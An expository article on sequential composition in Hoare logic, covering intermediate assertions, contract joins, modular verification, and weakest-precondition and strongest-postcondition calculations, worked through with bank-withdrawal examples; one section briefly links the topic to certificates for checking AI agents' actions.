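# Sequential composition in Hoare logic and the need for intermediate assertions

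## Hoare triples and the rule for running one step after another

Hoare logic is a system of rules for proving that a program meets its specification. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare (1934–2026) introduced it for a very small language in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He soon extended it to recursive procedures, and later work extended it to parallel programs and object-oriented code. For each step of a program, the prover states a condition to assume beforehand and a condition to guarantee afterwards, and shows that the step leads from the first to the second. Because each step starts in the state the previous one left, these proofs combine into a proof of the whole program only if each step's guarantee implies the next step's assumption.

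### States, assertions and triples

A state consists of the values, at one moment, of everything the proof covers. For a small program, these are the values of its variables, such as x = 3 and y = 8. For a program that moves money or edits documents, they also include account balances and file contents. An assertion is a statement that is true or false of a state. For example, x ≤ y is true when x = 3 and y = 8, and false when x = 9 and y = 8. The assertion True holds of every state, and the assertion False holds of none. One assertion implies another when every state that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, as x = 3 implies x > 0.

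A Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}, places a step S between two assertions. It is the claim that if P holds before S runs and S finishes, Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Some examples, in which the sign := means that the variable on the left takes the value on the right:

- {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1}
- {balance ≥ 100} withdraw 100 {balance ≥ 0}
- {True} x := 5; y := 0 {x = 5}

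All of these are valid. The last has the precondition True, so it applies from any starting state. Its postcondition doesn't mention y, although the program sets y to 0. The triple is still valid because a postcondition can omit most of what a step did.

Hoare wrote P {Q} R, with braces around the program. The modern habit is to put them around the assertions instead. Apt and Olderog (2019) explain in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* that this lets a prover write further assertions between steps in the program text.

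The condition "and S finishes" is easy to overlook, but a triple guarantees nothing if S never finishes. Hoare told his readers to understand the notation as "provided that the program successfully terminates". The online textbook Software Foundations, in *Hoare Logic, Part I*, has an exercise on whether {True} while true do skip {False} is valid. The command skip does nothing, and the loop repeats it forever. No state satisfies False, but the triple is valid because the program never reaches a final state in which the postcondition could fail. The same exercise includes {x = 2 ∧ x = 3} x := 5 {x = 0}, which is valid because no starting state meets the precondition (∧ means "and").

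Logicians call this kind of claim partial correctness. Proving that a program finishes takes a separate argument. Hoare counted a program as failing to finish if it looped forever, ran out of storage, or exceeded the operating system's time limit. Apart from showing that there are no infinite loops, he thought it probably better to prove the conditional claim and let the machine give a warning when it had to abandon a run.

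### The rules for assignment, consequence and composition

A prover could in principle establish a triple from the definition, by considering every state in which the step might start. Hoare's rules replace that with operations on the text of the program and its assertions. The rule for assignment is an axiom, which means that its instances need no further proof:

{Q[x := t]} x := t {Q}

Here Q[x := t] stands for the assertion Q with the expression t replacing every x. After the assignment, x has the value that t had before it, so whatever must be true of x afterwards must be true of t beforehand. For example, x ≤ 5 holds after the step x := x + 1 only if x + 1 ≤ 5 holds before it.

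Hoare's assignment axiom works backward, from the postcondition to the precondition. The forward version that many people expect, {True} x := t {x = t}, is wrong, and Software Foundations sets its refutation as an exercise. If t is x + 1, the postcondition becomes x = x + 1, which no number satisfies. The rule fails because the x inside t refers to the old value, while the x outside it refers to the new one. The American computer scientist Robert Floyd gave a correct forward rule in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), two years before Hoare's axiom, but it has to introduce a name for the old value. If 0 ≤ x ≤ y holds before x := x + 1, Floyd's rule gives the postcondition that there is some x₀ such that x = x₀ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ y. Hoare's substitution avoids the extra name, and Edsger Dijkstra later applied the same backward reading to every kind of statement under the name of weakest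 preconditions. Hoare's axiom does require t to be free of side effects, so that evaluating it changes nothing else in the state.

The rule of consequence adjusts the assertions around a step that already has a proof:

If P implies P′, and {P′} S {Q′}, and Q′ implies Q, then {P} S {Q}.

The rule of consequence lets a prover assume more before a step and claim less after it. For example, the assignment axiom gives {x + 1 < 5} x := x + 1 {x < 5}, but most people would rather read {x < 4} x := x + 1 {x < 5}. Since x < 4 implies x + 1 < 5, the second triple follows from the first. The rule does not let the prover weaken the precondition. If the precondition were x < 5, the program may start at x = 4 and finish at x = 5, which violates the postcondition.

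Hoare logic cannot itself prove the implications in this rule. Apt and Olderog note that the rule assumes a separate proof system that deals only with assertions. That system is arithmetic when the assertions are about whole numbers, but assertions about files or bank accounts need a theory of those objects.

The rule of composition deals with two steps in a row:

If {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q}, then {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.

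If the first step leads from P to R, and the second from R to Q, then running one after the other leads from P to Q. R is the intermediate assertion. It appears in both premises but not in the conclusion, so whoever writes the proof has to find it without being given it in the specification of the whole program. The same rule covers longer sequences. Hoare treated S₁; S₂; S₃ as S₁ followed by the single program (S₂; S₃), and nested longer sequences in the same way, so a sequence of n steps needs n − 1 intermediate assertions.

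In Hoare's wording, the proven result of the first part must be "identical" with the precondition of the second. He meant this literally. The rule compares two pieces of text, and x > 0 is not the same text as 0 < x. Taken alone, this would make the rule nearly useless, because two people who prove things about two steps will seldom arrive at the same formula in the middle. Suppose that x and y are whole numbers, and that the two proved triples are

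- {True} x := 5 {x = 5}
- {x > 0} y := x − 1 {y ≥ 0}

The middle assertions differ, so composition does not apply yet. But x = 5 implies x > 0, and the rule of consequence turns the first triple into {True} x := 5 {x > 0}. Now the texts match, and composition gives {True} x := 5; y := x − 1 {y ≥ 0}. The prover could equally have strengthened the second precondition to x = 5. The two rules together therefore amount to a more generous one:

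If {P} S₁ {R₁} and R₁ implies R₂ and {R₂} S₂ {Q}, then {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.

This is the form that matters in practice. The first step may guarantee far more than the second assumes, as long as the guarantee implies the assumption.

### Why the composition rule is sound

A rule of inference is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. We can show that the composition rule is sound by following one state through both steps.

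Suppose P holds in a state s₀ and the program S₁; S₂, started in s₀, finishes. Then S₁ finished in some state s₁, and S₂ started in s₁ and finished in some state s₂. Since P holds in s₀, R₁ holds in s₁ by the first triple. R₁ implies R₂, so R₂ also holds in s₁. By the second triple, Q holds in s₂, as the conclusion requires. If either step runs forever, the conclusion holds trivially because it covers only runs that finish. The lecture version of *Hoare Logic, Part I* gives a four-line proof of the plain rule, with a single R, in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

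The argument uses the first triple and no other fact about how S₁ works. Hoare concluded from this that a programmer may replace any subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. For the same reason, if S₁ makes a useful fact true but R₁ leaves it out, the proof about S₂ cannot use that fact.

The argument also assumes that S₂ starts in s₁, the state in which S₁ ended. If something changes the state in between, such as another program or a person editing the same file, S₂ starts in a different state and the argument no longer applies. Hoare's rules assume a single program running undisturbed, and he listed parallel execution among the areas they did not cover.

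### The start of Hoare's division proof

Hoare demonstrated the rules on a program that divides x by y using only subtraction. It leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r, and all the variables are nonnegative whole numbers:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)

With x = 17 and y = 5, r starts at 17 and falls to 12, 7 and 2 while q rises to 3, and 17 = 2 + 5·3. The formal proof has twelve lines. The first five deal with the two assignments before the loop and use each of the rules above.

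| Line | Justification | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | True implies x = x + y·0 |
| 2 | assignment axiom | {x = x + y·0} r := x {x = r + y·0} |
| 3 | assignment axiom | {x = r + y·0} q := 0 {x = r + y·q} |
| 4 | consequence, from lines 1 and 2 | {True} r := x {x = r + y·0} |
| 5 | composition, from lines 4 and 3 | {True} r := x; q := 0 {x = r + y·q} |

The proof is easier to follow from the bottom. The formula x = r + y·q must be true when the loop starts. The last step before the loop is q := 0, so by the assignment axiom its precondition is the same formula with 0 in place of q, which is x = r + y·0 (line 3). This precondition must be true after the previous step, r := x. Replacing r with x gives x = x + y·0 (line 2). This is true of all numbers, so the program needs no precondition, as lines 1 and 4 show. Line 5 combines the two assignments.

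The intermediate assertion is x = r + y·0, which simplifies to x = r. Hoare kept the y·0 so that the postcondition of line 4 and the precondition of line 3 would be the same text, as his composition rule requires. With x = r, he would have had to use the rule of consequence again.

He also could not have used the final formula, x = r + y·q, as the intermediate assertion. Suppose q holds a leftover value of 9 when the program starts with x = 17 and y = 5. After r := x, the formula x = r + y·0 is true because 17 = 17 + 5·0, but the final formula is false because 17 + 5·9 is 62. It becomes true only when the second assignment sets q to 0.

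The remaining seven lines show that every pass through the loop preserves x = r + y·q. They use the composition rule twice more, once inside the loop body, where the intermediate assertion is x = r + y·(1 + q), and once in the last line, to combine the loop with line 5. The final theorem has the precondition True, and its postcondition is that x = r + y·q is true and y ≤ r is false, so the remainder is smaller than the divisor.

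That theorem also covers division by zero. If y = 0, then y ≤ r is always true and subtracting y doesn't make r smaller, so the loop runs forever and the triple is valid because there is no final state. Hoare knew this, and described this kind of validity as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Floyd had used the same division example in 1967, but he assumed y > 0 and also proved that the program stops.

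### From Turing to Hoare

People wrote assertions between the steps of a program before any of these rules existed. *Flow Diagrams, Assertions, and Formal Methods*, a history of the subject, identifies assertion boxes in the flow diagrams that Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann devised in the mid-1940s. In June 1949 Alan Turing gave a talk in Cambridge called "Checking a Large Routine", which Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?*. Turing began with a sum of five four-digit numbers. A checker given only the total, 26104, has to go through the whole addition at one sitting because of the carries, but a checker who also has the column totals can confirm one column at a time, for instance that 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29. Turing proposed that programmers divide the checking of a program in the same way, by writing down assertions about the states the machine can reach.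 The checker could then verify the assertions in any order and "quite independently". His example was a routine that computes factorials by repeated addition.

In 1966 Peter Naur verified a program that finds the greatest element in an array, using assertions he called "snapshots", but he gave no proof rules for them. Floyd supplied rules for flowcharts the following year. He attached a proposition to each arrow and required that if control enters a command with the proposition on the incoming arrow true, it must leave, "if at all", with the proposition on the outgoing arrow true. Induction on the number of commands executed then extends this guarantee to the whole run. When an arrow has two assertions, the earlier must imply the later. This is the same condition needed to combine two proved steps. Floyd claimed no originality for this way of proving programs correct and credited ideas of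 Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn.

Hoare described his treatment as essentially Floyd's, applied to program text instead of flowcharts. The change was more important than this description suggests, because program text is made of parts within parts and a proof can follow that structure, with one rule for each way of building a larger program out of smaller ones. Apt and Olderog credit this change with extending the method to programs that do not fit readily into a flowchart, such as recursive procedures.

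### Certificates for the actions of AI systems

Some AI safety researchers now want checkable evidence for what AI systems do. A gatekeeper is a checker that must approve each action an AI system proposes before the system carries it out. A certificate is evidence, attached to an action, that the gatekeeper or a later verifier can check. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) requires that a certificate be finite and that the check always finish. There, a certificate shows that a program fits a rule, such as never performing a forbidden operation. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) gives each action of an AI agent a precondition and a postcondition. An AI system usually takes more than one action, and the gatekeeper has to judge the second in the state the first has produced. If the first action's certificate shows only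 that the action is safe, is that enough to verify the second, and if not, what else would it have to show?

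## Checking whether two proved steps join

To compose two proved steps, the first step's postcondition must imply the second step's precondition. This implication also determines whether a certificate for one action is enough to verify the next. The point between the steps is called the join, and it holds when the implication does. Each step has a contract, which is the precondition and postcondition its author publishes, and other proofs may use nothing else about the step. A prover can check the join from the two contracts alone, without running either step or repeating either proof.

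### The check

The check has four parts:

1. Take the first step's postcondition and the second step's precondition.
2. Rename variables so that each name means the same thing in both assertions.
3. Ask whether every state that satisfies the postcondition also satisfies the precondition.
4. If the answer is not an obvious yes, look for a counterexample, which is a state that satisfies the postcondition but not the precondition.

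Renaming is necessary because people write contracts for general use, and each contract has its own variable names. *Gradual Program Verification* (Bader, Aldrich and Tanter, 2018) uses a procedure called withdraw, which takes a balance and an amount and returns the new balance. It requires balance ≥ amount and guarantees result ≥ 0. The example program starts with a balance of 100 and calls withdraw twice, for 30 and then for 40. It stores the first result in the variable balance, so result ≥ 0 becomes balance ≥ 0. The second call has 40 as its amount, so balance ≥ amount becomes balance ≥ 40. A prover can compare the two assertions only after these substitutions.

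Contracts that mention earlier values need more care. In *The Why and How of Deductive Program Verification*, Filliâtre (2026) gives the example of a procedure that adds v to a counter r. Its postcondition includes r = old r + v, where old r is the value of r before the call. If a program calls it twice, to add 5 and then 7, old r stands for a different number each time, and using one name for both would produce nonsense. Filliâtre's rule for calls therefore introduces fresh variables, which gives r₁ = r₀ + 5 and r₂ = r₁ + 7.

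The implication has to hold in every state. Both balance ≥ 0 and balance ≥ 40 are true when the balance is 100, but only the first is true when it is 10, so balance ≥ 0 does not imply balance ≥ 40. Frade and Pinto (2008) warn in *Verification Conditions for Source-level Imperative Programs* that the usual way of writing the rule of consequence hides this requirement.

An automatic prover can do the last two parts together by searching for a state in which the postcondition is true and the precondition false. The join holds if the prover shows that no such state exists, and fails if it finds one. The prover may also stop without an answer, since no algorithm settles every question of this kind. *Your Proof Fails?* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with lists of whole numbers that start at 0, in which each later element is at least 0 and at most one more than the element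 before it, so no element is larger than its position in the list. The program adds 1 to an element, and the prover has to show that the result is not too big for the machine. It fails because the bound needs induction along the list, which the prover does not attempt. The proof succeeds once somebody states the bound as a lemma. Nothing was wrong with the program or either contract, so a prover that stops without an answer has not shown that a join fails.

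### Two withdrawals from one account

Let b be the balance of an account, and let withdraw be the step b := b − 60, with this contract:

{b ≥ 60} withdraw {b ≥ 0}

The contract is true because, by the assignment axiom, b ≥ 0 holds after the assignment exactly when b − 60 ≥ 0, that is, b ≥ 60, holds before it.

Two withdrawals in a row do not join, because the first one's postcondition, b ≥ 0, does not imply the second one's precondition, b ≥ 60. Both contracts use b for the same balance, so the conditions can be compared without renaming. Any balance from 0 up to but not including 60, such as 40, satisfies b ≥ 0 but not b ≥ 60.

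This result is easy to over-read. It establishes that the contract allows a balance of 40 between the withdrawals, but whether the account ever has that balance depends on where it starts:

| Starting balance | After the first withdrawal | After the second withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | −20 |
| 150 | 90 | 30 |

The program actually reaches the counterexample when the balance starts at 100, and the second withdrawal overdraws the account. When the balance starts at 150, both withdrawals are fine, but this can't be proved from the published contracts because they guarantee only b ≥ 0 after the first withdrawal, whatever the starting balance. The program of Bader and colleagues has the same problem. Its balance goes from 100 to 70 to 30 without error, but the verifier rejects the second call because balance ≥ 0 does not imply balance ≥ 40.

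### Three causes of a failed join

When the balance starts at 100, the sequence itself is wrong, because a real run reaches a state in which the second step's precondition is false. A more exact contract would not help, since it would only show that the balance is 40. The programmer has to change the program, for instance by making the second withdrawal smaller or by checking the balance before it. If the starting balance can vary, requiring b ≥ 120 at the start also fixes the problem.

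Starting from 150, the sequence is right and the proof has too little information. Here the real first step always leaves a state that suits the second step, but its contract also allows states that do not. The repair is to strengthen the first postcondition. An exact version needs a name for the balance before the withdrawal:

{b = B ∧ b ≥ 60} withdraw {b = B − 60}

B is a ghost variable, which appears in the proof but not in the program. Gordon's *Specification and Verification I* (2009) uses the same device to specify a program that swaps X and Y, with the precondition X = x ∧ Y = y and the postcondition X = y ∧ Y = x. In the account example, B is 150 for the first withdrawal, so the balance afterwards is 90, which satisfies b ≥ 60. For the second withdrawal B is 90, and the final balance is 30. From 100, the same contract gives a balance of 40, which does not satisfy b ≥ 60, so the join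 still correctly fails. Since B is at least 60, the new postcondition implies the old one, and callers who relied on b ≥ 0 can keep their proofs.

An exact postcondition often contains more than the next step needs, and a prover can calculate how much is enough. Without that calculation, it is hard to diagnose a failed proof. *Refinement Types* (2020) describes a function that joins two lists, each without repeated elements and with no elements in common. The combined list therefore has no repeats, but the checker rejects the code even though no counterexample exists. The tutorial calls this a significant stumbling block because it is difficult to work out where extra information is needed and what it should be.

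A join can also fail because the second step demands more than it needs. Suppose that the step after the first withdrawal is a deposit of 20, and that its author copied the precondition from withdraw:

{b ≥ 60} b := b + 20 {b ≥ 0}

This triple is valid, but the withdrawal's postcondition, b ≥ 0, does not imply the deposit's precondition, b ≥ 60, so the two steps do not join. The deposit establishes the same postcondition from b ≥ 0, so the steps join if its precondition is weakened to b ≥ 0.

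*Program Checking with Less Hassle* (Tschannen, Furia and colleagues, 2014) gives a more realistic case. A routine sorts an array of true and false values, and its contract requires at least one element. A program that creates an empty array and then sorts it fails verification, although the routine handles an empty array correctly by doing nothing. The contract only needs to require that the array exists.

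Weakening a step's precondition can break the step's own proof. When Bader and colleagues try the precondition balance ≥ 0 for withdraw, the proof of the procedure fails, since withdrawing 40 from a balance of 10 leaves −30. A precondition can also look unnecessary only because the postcondition is weak. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb, 2025) shows a binary search that requires a sorted array but guarantees nothing about its answer. The verifier checks only that the search stays within the array, which it does whether or not the array is sorted. Removing the requirement would make the routine easier to join to earlier steps, but a caller who wants the search to find things needs the array to be sorted. Adding the missing guarantee is the better repair, and it makes the precondition necessary.

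### Telling the causes apart

The counterexample alone is not enough to identify the cause, since b = 40 is a counterexample in all three account examples, but looking inside the steps is. Tschannen and colleagues verify each routine twice, once using the contracts of the procedures it calls and once after inlining, which replaces each call with the procedure's body. If the proof fails with the contracts and succeeds with the bodies, the contracts are probably at fault. Inlining one step at a time shows which contract to repair. In the table below, the goal is to end with b ≥ 0.

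| Sequence | With the body of the first step | With the body of the second step | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 100, withdraw 60, withdraw 60 | fails, since the balance is 40 | fails, since the balance could be 40 | change the program |
| Start at 150, withdraw 60, withdraw 60 | succeeds, since the balance is 90 | fails, since the balance could be 40 | strengthen the first postcondition |
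| Start at 100, withdraw 60, deposit 20 with precondition b ≥ 60 | fails, since the balance is 40 | succeeds, since b ≥ 0 is enough for the deposit | weaken the second precondition |

Petiot and colleagues use automatically generated tests for a similar purpose. Their tool, STADY, first searches for an input on which the real program violates an assertion. If it finds none, it replaces a called procedure with code that may produce any result the procedure's contract allows, and searches for an input on which this version fails. Such an input shows that the contract is too weak.

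Sometimes contracts are too weak only in combination. In one example, a program calls three procedures that each add 2 to x, but each contract guarantees only that x grows by at least 1. The whole program must add at least 4. If STADY replaces one procedure with its contract, the total is still at least 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If it replaces all three, the total may be as low as 3, which reveals the weakness. The tool therefore tests the contracts one at a time and then all together.

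The evaluation of STADY used 928 altered versions of 20 correct C programs, each with a single change to the code or the specification. The prover verified 80 of them. STADY produced a counterexample for 824 of the remaining 848, or 97.2%. In 776 cases it found a direct conflict between code and specification, and its search through weakened contracts found the other 48. The programs had only 35 to 100 lines, and a single planted change is probably easier to diagnose than a half-written specification.

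### Why verifiers use the contract and ignore the body

Most program verifiers use contracts, an approach called modular verification, even though inlining can prove that two withdrawals from 150 are fine. One example is Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. When Dafny checks a method, its term for this kind of procedure, it ignores the bodies of all other methods. In Filliâtre's summary, the caller must ensure the precondition and may assume the postcondition, while the proof of the procedure assumes the precondition and must ensure the postcondition. He compares this to a compiler's type checking.

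At each call, a modular verifier checks that the precondition holds, discards all facts about variables the procedure may change, and then assumes the postcondition. For the first withdrawal from 150, it checks 150 ≥ 60, discards the value of b, and assumes b ≥ 0. At the second withdrawal, it can use b ≥ 0 but no longer the value 150.

The official Dafny guide illustrates the effect with a method Abs that returns the absolute value of a number. Its only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. When a program sets v to Abs(3), Dafny can prove v ≥ 0 but not v = 3, even though the body returns 3 for that input. The guide then gives another body that always returns 0. This body satisfies the same contract but makes v = 3 false, so v = 3 does not follow from the contract alone. Adding the postcondition that the result equals the input whenever the input is at least 0 rules out the second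 body and makes v = 3 provable.

The withdrawal contract is just as permissive. A body that sets b to 0 satisfies {b ≥ 60} withdraw {b ≥ 0}, but the second withdrawal's precondition, b ≥ 60, would then be false whatever the starting balance.

This also makes contracts useful, because it gives programmers the freedom Hoare described to replace a body and verify only the new one, without redoing the callers' proofs. If a caller's proof used the fact that Abs(3) is 3 and no contract guaranteed it, a change to Abs could break that proof. Hoare also pointed out that a proof about a subroutine can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it. The course notes *Lectures 6 and 7* do this for a function that passes the result of min to add. The proof uses the specifications of min and add, without using their code, and applies the rule of consequence where the specifications don't quite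 match.

Speed is another reason. The Dafny guide attributes much of the verifier's reasonable speed to this practice, and Tschannen and colleagues consider modular verification necessary for large programs. When they inlined a recursive example to a depth of 3, verification took 1.44 seconds. At a depth of 8, it took 112 seconds, and the code given to the prover grew from 1,201 lines to 20,302.

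The drawback is that somebody has to write contracts that are good enough. Across eight small programs totaling 477 lines, Tschannen and colleagues needed 128 annotations for purely modular proofs and 40 when they could also inline procedures and write out loops. But some of the proofs with fewer annotations covered only arrays of six elements, and others covered only the particular calls in the program.

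In *Specify less to prove more*, a post about the same work, Meyer defends inlining for small helper routines that belong to the program under verification. Suppose a helper works only for x > 0 but its contract omits this condition. The helper is wrong as a general-purpose routine, and modular verification should reject it. But if the program calls it only with positive numbers, inlining the body can show that the program is correct. Dafny makes a similar exception for what it calls functions, which consist of a single expression. Their bodies stay visible to callers, so Dafny can prove abs(3) = 3 without a postcondition.

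Inlining is also useful before the contracts exist. *Verification-Preserving Inlining in Automatic Separation Logic Verifiers (extended version)* (2022) recommends it for finding errors early, so that developers don't waste time writing contracts for an incorrect program. But inlining usually stops at a fixed depth, and success up to that depth is not a general proof. Tschannen and colleagues implemented their method in the verifier that *AutoProof* (2015) describes. That paper classes the second attempt as unsound in general, and the verifier uses it to suggest repairs.

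### Why successful runs do not establish the join

Withdrawing 60 twice works from starting balances of 150, 200 and 1,000. The balances between the withdrawals are 90, 140 and 940, all at least 60. These runs check only three states, but the implication must hold in every state where b ≥ 0. Any starting balance of at least 60 but below 120 satisfies the first withdrawal's precondition and leads to an overdraft, and a tester who never picks one will see only successes. Frade and Pinto point out more generally that a set of sample starting states can never be exhaustive. Hoare had earlier described how a programmer tries "a reasonably wide variety of example cases" and then believes that the program will always work.

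More runs would not prove that the two steps join. Even if the account always starts with at least 150, so that every possible run succeeds, the postcondition b ≥ 0 does not imply the precondition b ≥ 60. The runs test the current body of withdraw, but the join depends on its contract. A new body that emptied the account would still satisfy that contract, and the earlier runs would then be irrelevant. The successful runs do suggest that the postcondition is too weak and worth strengthening.

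A single failed run, by contrast, proves that the sequence is wrong for that starting balance, as the run from 100 does. Testing can also settle a question when there are few enough cases to cover them all. In the example with the missing lemma, Petiot and colleagues limited the lists to fewer than five elements, and STADY then explored every path through the program without finding a counterexample. This rules out both a program error and a weak contract for lists of that size, but for longer lists it is only a reason to suspect the prover first.

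## Finding the intermediate assertion

The composition rule needs an assertion R between two steps but gives no method for finding one. In a program without loops, a prover can calculate R from either end. Working backward from the final postcondition gives the condition required between the steps, and working forward from the initial precondition gives the condition known to hold there. A proof exists exactly when the known condition implies the required one. The prover may then use either condition as R, or any assertion that follows from the known condition and implies the required one.

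### Working backward from the postcondition

The weakest precondition of a step S for a postcondition Q is the least demanding assertion before S that ensures Q afterwards. The notation for it is wp(S, Q). It holds in exactly those states from which S, if it finishes, always finishes in a state where Q is true. It follows that

{P} S {Q} is valid exactly when P implies wp(S, Q).

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, presented the idea as a tightening of Hoare's. Hoare's preconditions were sufficient for the right result, and Dijkstra wanted them to be necessary as well. His definition also required S to terminate, which makes no difference for assignments and ordinary conditionals because they always terminate.

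Three rules cover programs built from assignments, sequences and conditionals (∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not"):

- wp(x := t, Q) = Q[x := t]
- wp(S₁; S₂, Q) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, Q))
- wp(if B then S₁ else S₂, Q) = (B ∧ wp(S₁, Q)) ∨ (¬B ∧ wp(S₂, Q))

The rule for assignment is Hoare's axiom written as an equation. For a sequence, the prover finds the weakest precondition of the last step and uses it as the postcondition of the step before. For a conditional, the prover finds the weakest precondition of each branch and pairs it with the test outcome that leads to that branch.

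In the account example, each withdrawal is b := b − 60 and the goal is b ≥ 0. Before the second withdrawal, b − 60 ≥ 0 must hold, or equivalently b ≥ 60. That becomes the goal of the first withdrawal, so b − 60 ≥ 60 must hold at the start, or equivalently b ≥ 120. Two withdrawals are therefore safe exactly when the starting balance is at least 120.

The conditional rule shows what happens if the second withdrawal checks the balance first:

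if b ≥ 60 then b := b − 60 else skip

The goal is again b ≥ 0. The first branch gives the condition b ≥ 60, and the second gives b < 60 ∧ b ≥ 0, since skip changes nothing. Their disjunction is b ≥ 0. The first withdrawal's original contract already guarantees this, so the checked withdrawal can follow it. From a balance of 100, the program withdraws 60 once and leaves 40.

A postcondition often has several parts, and the prover can handle them separately, because the weakest precondition for Q₁ ∧ Q₂ is the conjunction of the weakest preconditions for Q₁ and Q₂. Dijkstra warned that the same is not true of "or" when a step can end in more than one way. Suppose a step sets x to either 0 or 1, and the starting state doesn't determine which. Every starting state ensures that x is 0 or 1, but none ensures x = 0 and none ensures x = 1.

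### Working forward from the precondition

The strongest postcondition, sp(S, P), is the most informative assertion that must hold after S when P holds before it. It is true of exactly those states in which S can finish after starting in a state that satisfies P. A triple {P} S {Q} is valid exactly when sp(S, P) implies Q. The corresponding rules are:

- sp(x := t, P) = there is some v such that x = t[x := v] and P[x := v]
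- sp(S₁; S₂, P) = sp(S₂, sp(S₁, P))
- sp(if B then S₁ else S₂, P) = sp(S₁, P ∧ B) ∨ sp(S₂, P ∧ ¬B)

The first is Floyd's assignment rule, where v is the value of x before the assignment. He called the result the "strongest verifiable consequent".

If the account starts with b = 150, then after the first withdrawal there is some v such that b = v − 60 and v = 150. This simplifies to b = 90. The same calculation for the second withdrawal gives b = 30.

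The forward calculation also shows that the published contract, {b ≥ 60} withdraw {b ≥ 0}, already has the strongest postcondition for its precondition. Starting from b ≥ 60, Floyd's rule gives b = v − 60 for some v ≥ 60, which is equivalent to b ≥ 0. Guaranteeing more requires changing the precondition, which the ghost variable B does by naming the starting balance.

Apt and Olderog trace a general form of this device to a 1975 master's thesis by Gorelick on recursive procedures. In Gorelick's "most general formula" for a procedure, the precondition names every starting value, and the postcondition is the strongest one for that precondition. With suitable auxiliary rules, a prover can derive every valid triple about the procedure from this formula.

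### When each direction is easier

Frade and Pinto annotate the same three assignments in both directions. The program starts with x = 5 and y = 10 and must end with x > 10 and y = 5.

| Point in the program | Working backward | Working forward |
|---|---|---|
| after aux := y | x + aux > 10 ∧ x = 5 | x = 5 ∧ y = 10 ∧ aux = 10 |
| after y := x | x + aux > 10 ∧ y = 5 | x = 5 ∧ y = 5 ∧ aux = 10 |
| after x := x + aux | x > 10 ∧ y = 5 | x = 15 ∧ y = 5 ∧ aux = 10 |

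Applying Floyd's rule once more gives the last forward entry; Frade and Pinto stop at the required postcondition. In the first row, the backward assertion omits y because the next assignment overwrites it. The forward assertion keeps everything the prover knows, even what later steps don't use.

Backward calculation is usually simpler because each assignment takes one substitution, whereas Floyd's rule adds another "there is some v" every time. Gordon and Collavizza (2010), in *Forward with Hoare*, give this as one reason why many automatic verifiers work backward. They also describe symbolic execution, which avoids accumulating these clauses. The prover names each variable's starting value and tracks the variable's current value as an expression in those names. In the account example, b goes from B to B − 60 to B − 120 without a new name at each step.

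Working forward has an advantage at conditionals, because the facts already established may settle the test. One of Gordon and Collavizza's examples computes the absolute difference between I and J, using two conditionals and a helper variable K. If I < J at the start, the first test is true, so K becomes 1. That makes the second test true as well, and the result is J − I. The prover can skip the other two branches. Working backward, the prover carries both branches of each conditional and removes the impossible cases by algebra, but still arrives at the precondition I < J.

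The choice also depends on what the prover has to start with. The backward method needs a postcondition. Someone trying to find out what an old, undocumented program does has no postcondition, but can discover one by working forward. If the precondition allows only one starting state, working forward is the same as running the program. Weakening the precondition covers more starting states at once, which Gordon and Collavizza describe as a smooth transition from testing to full verification.

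### The range of valid intermediate assertions

The two calculations meet between the steps, where they settle whether a proof exists:

{P} S₁; S₂ {Q} is valid exactly when sp(S₁, P) implies wp(S₂, Q).

One direction follows from the rules of composition and consequence. The triples {P} S₁ {sp(S₁, P)} and {wp(S₂, Q)} S₂ {Q} are valid by definition, so if sp(S₁, P) implies wp(S₂, Q), the rules give {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.

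For the other direction, suppose the triple is valid, and let s₁ be any state that satisfies sp(S₁, P). By definition, S₁ can reach s₁ from some state s₀ that satisfies P. If S₂ then runs from s₁ and finishes in s₂, the two runs form a run of S₁; S₂ from s₀, so Q holds in s₂. Q holds in every such s₂, so s₁ satisfies wp(S₂, Q), and the implication holds.

By the same definitions, {P} S₁ {R} is valid exactly when the strongest postcondition sp(S₁, P) implies R, and {R} S₂ {Q} is valid exactly when R implies the weakest precondition wp(S₂, Q). Any assertion that meets both conditions can serve as R. If any assertion does, then sp(S₁, P) and wp(S₂, Q) both do. In a proof about sequences in *Methods and Logics for Proving Programs*, Cousot (1990) uses the weakest precondition of the second step as the intermediate assertion.

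For two withdrawals with the goal b ≥ 0, the range depends on the starting balance:

| At the start | Known after the first withdrawal | Needed before the second | Valid intermediate assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 150 | b = 90 | b ≥ 60 | b = 90, b ≥ 90, b ≥ 60 and others |
| b ≥ 120 | b ≥ 60 | b ≥ 60 | only b ≥ 60, or an equivalent |
| b = 100 | b = 40 | b ≥ 60 | none |

If the balance starts at 150, the assertions b ≥ 75 and 60 ≤ b ≤ 1,000 also work. The assertion b ≥ 0 is too weak because it allows a balance of 40, which is too little for the second withdrawal. The assertion b ≥ 100 would guarantee enough for the second withdrawal, but it is too strong because the first withdrawal leaves a balance of 90.

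If the implication sp(S₁, P) ⇒ wp(S₂, Q) fails, no choice of R can complete the proof. Every state that satisfies sp(S₁, P) is one that S₁ can reach from P, and if such a state does not satisfy wp(S₂, Q), then S₂ can finish from it with Q false. The counterexample is therefore part of an actual faulty run, and the prover has to change the program, the precondition or the goal. This is more serious than a failed implication between published contracts, where the program may never reach the counterexample.

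### Choosing within the range

Any assertion in the range can be used to prove the same triple about the whole sequence, but the choice matters when somebody later replaces one of the steps.

A weaker intermediate assertion allows more first steps. If R is b ≥ 60, the first step could instead withdraw 90 from the 150 or deposit 60 into an empty account, and the proof about the second step would still hold. If R is b = 90, neither replacement establishes R, although the second withdrawal would be safe after either one.

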